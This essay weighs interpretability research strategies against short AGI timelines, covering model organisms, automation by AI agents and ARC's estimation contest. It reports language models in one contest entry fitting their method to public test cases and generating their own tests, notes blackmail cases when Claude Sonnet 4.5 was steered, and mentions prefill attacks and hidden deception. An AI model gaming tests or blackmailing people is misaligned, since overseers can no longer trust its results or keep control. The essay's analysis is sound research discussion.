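Short timelines favour research that can finish soon. DeepMind's team gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years, and Anthropic's new horizon is 6 to 18 months. Suppose researchers think there is a 60% chance that powerful AI will arrive within five years. A programme that needs ten years can help in at most 40% of cases. To match the expected value of a two-year project that is equally likely to succeed, the ten-year programme must be worth at least 2.5 times as much if it succeeds.

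Advocates of ambitious work can accept this calculation because they expect success to be worth far more than that. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a question posted online, suggests that ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, which could "flip the alignment game-board". The questioner does not see how pragmatic work would do anything similar, and asks whether it merely makes existing strategies more effective.

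Nanda had given a partial answer in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He wrote that interpretability would be worth the investment if it helped with the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, even if it did nothing to make superintelligence safer. Those earlier systems might help make their successors safe. This is a reasonable strategy, but it leaves the hardest problem to later researchers or to AI.

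Short timelines also lead some people away from both programmes. One commenter on DeepMind's post objected to the feeling that there is no longer time for the real work, and argued that researchers should try to gain more time, which would mean moving some of them into activism and policy. If they slowed AI development, ambitious interpretability would probably benefit most, because it needs the most time.

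### If future systems are different

Ambitious and pragmatic researchers also disagree about what will still be useful when AI changes. Gao argues that people who know why a method works can better judge whether it will still work after a change in design. The DeepMind team replies that anyone who expects AGI to be very different from language models should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety research, and that much of what mechanistic interpretability researchers do fails to carry over anyway. If AGI comes soon, the team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to present ones.

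The arguments from time and from transfer are therefore connected. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the less AI designs will have changed, and the more useful studies of today's models will be. If it takes 20 years, ambitious researchers have time to finish, but a detailed account of a 2026 model may by then be only of historical interest, so they need findings that hold for many designs. The DeepMind team suggests concentrating on subjects that have stayed relevant for years, such as superposition. But Cammarata has doubts about superposition, so even this choice is uncertain.

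Gao hopes to learn from small models how to understand larger ones. But DeepMind's team demands a stronger justification for projects on toy models, very small language models and model organisms, because researchers may end up studying quirks that frontier models don't have.

One commenter thought model organisms could be more informative than ordinary models, and gave the example of prefill attacks, which force the opening words of a model's answer. These attacks may work well today because current models don't recognize them, but future models probably will. Researchers could therefore teach a model about prefill attacks and test whether the attacks still extract hidden information. Someone replied that this could test one specific change that researchers expect, but doubted that they would discover much by exploring such a model freely.

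This division is sensible because a model organism can show that a method fails under a particular condition, even if the organism is unrealistic in other ways. Success on a model organism is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a future system, which may differ in ways nobody thought to build into the organism.

### When AI agents do the research

Automation could make ambitious interpretability more feasible, because a research programme that would take people ten years might take AI agents much less time. So far, the agents have done best on tasks where a computer can score their work.

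The clearest measurement comes from a neighbouring field, where Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had developed ways to reduce ten known alignment failures, such as deception and flattering users. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. However, the agents could try a method, see its score and revise it many times, while each person submitted a single idea. Researchers had also already identified each failure and built a way to measure it.

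Interpretability results show a similar pattern. Agents have written good descriptions of neurons, and another model can score those descriptions against new text. But the agent that looked for a planted goal without seeing the training data succeeded in at most 15% of runs.

### A contest with an exact score

The Alignment Research Center's estimation contest is a useful test because every entry gets an exact score. Entrants receive the weights of untrained networks and must estimate the average of each of 256 outputs with limited computation. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that a highly capable model is unlikely to fall for staged temptations, so researchers need ways to learn about rare behaviour from the weights. The prize money is $50,000 for the first phase and $100,000 for the second, according to jamesrahenry's *Predicting a network without running*.

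One entrant in the first phase had language models do almost all of the research. After the score suddenly improved, a second model checked the work and found that the first had fitted its method to the public test cases. The entrant banned this, then found a later model generating its own test cases and banned using those for evaluation too.

The models got through a lot of work and rejected 69 ideas, though a mistake in their analysis reversed at least one of those verdicts. The method they settled on relies mainly on sampling. With eight times as many samples, its average squared error fell to about 13% of its earlier value, almost exactly the improvement ordinary sampling would give. The best purely analytical method they tried had an error about 17 times as large. The models therefore improved the score without making much progress on the mechanistic estimates ARC wants. This is only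 one entry, and others may have made more progress on those estimates.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had allowed for this difference in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, which set aside a fifth of the money in each phase for the method that most improves understanding. ARC's researchers choose that winner at their own discretion, so even in a contest with an exact score, people still have to decide whether a method explains anything. The researchers say they are less interested in heavy sampling and in "opaque LLM-optimized code".

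### What automation would have to cover

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a forecast from May 2026, ranks mechanistic interpretability second among ten fields, behind scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. Interpretability gets the maximum score for how easily researchers can check results, but the author expects new methods to need human insight. The author, a newcomer to safety research, calls the ranking rough.

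The full marks are based largely on techniques like steering, where researchers can observe what the model does afterwards. They can see whether a vector changed the behaviour, but not why. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, they could easily count the cases of blackmail, but explaining them was much harder.

Two commenters were more doubtful about ambitious work. One thought that comprehensive reverse engineering might be slightly easier to automate than other important alignment problems, but that language models could not yet make new advances in it. The other expected all the fields to be automated at about the same time, once models could explore broadly instead of only solving narrow problems with checkable answers.

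How soon that might happen depends on the pace of progress. In a forecast from earlier in 2026, David Demitri Africa considered three rates. At the slowest, AI could handle tasks of about two and a half days by April 2027. At the middle rate, researchers could hand over week-long experimental tasks by mid-2027, but not a full cycle of research. At the fastest, with task length doubling about every 90 days, researchers would mostly be managing AI systems by then.

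Faster AI research could leave interpretability with less time. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most research on AI capabilities will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering. It stresses that the estimate is uncertain. If the forecast is right, powerful AI will arrive sooner, and researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability will have fewer years to use AI assistants in their own work.

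Barez's January 2026 research agenda from Oxford, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes letting human experts supply the feedback. For example, a doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis would ask for the reason, and an AI agent would look for the features or circuits responsible and explain them in medical terms. If the doctor spotted a mistake, the agent would compare several ways of correcting it, permanently change the model, and test for side effects. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors, and would count it as a failure if it made them trust a wrong answer. The complete system doesn't exist yet.

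One of the agenda's examples shows how much depends on the expert. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The agent finds that the model ignored the flight, which the agenda connects with jet lag, and can steer the model's later answers accordingly. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs. An agent could explain the model's reasoning faithfully and carry out the expert's correction perfectly, yet leave the model more dangerous. For hidden deception, there may be no expert who already knows the right answer.

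*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between judging a piece of research directly and judging the process that produced it. Gao's tests would let people judge an agent's explanation directly, because a computer can make the swaps and measure the result. But methods still score zero on the strongest tests, and an agent trying to pass weaker ones could exploit their flaws, as the models in the contest did with the public test cases. Where no good test exists, researchers would have to trust the agent, and Olah's worry about using one AI to audit another would apply again.

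The time automation saves therefore depends on how much of the work researchers can check. Suppose ambitious interpretability would take people ten years, and agents do the checkable part 20 times faster. If eight years of the work are checkable, the whole programme takes 2.4 years. If only five are, it takes 5.25 years, which is too late if AGI arrives within the two to five years that DeepMind's team takes most seriously.
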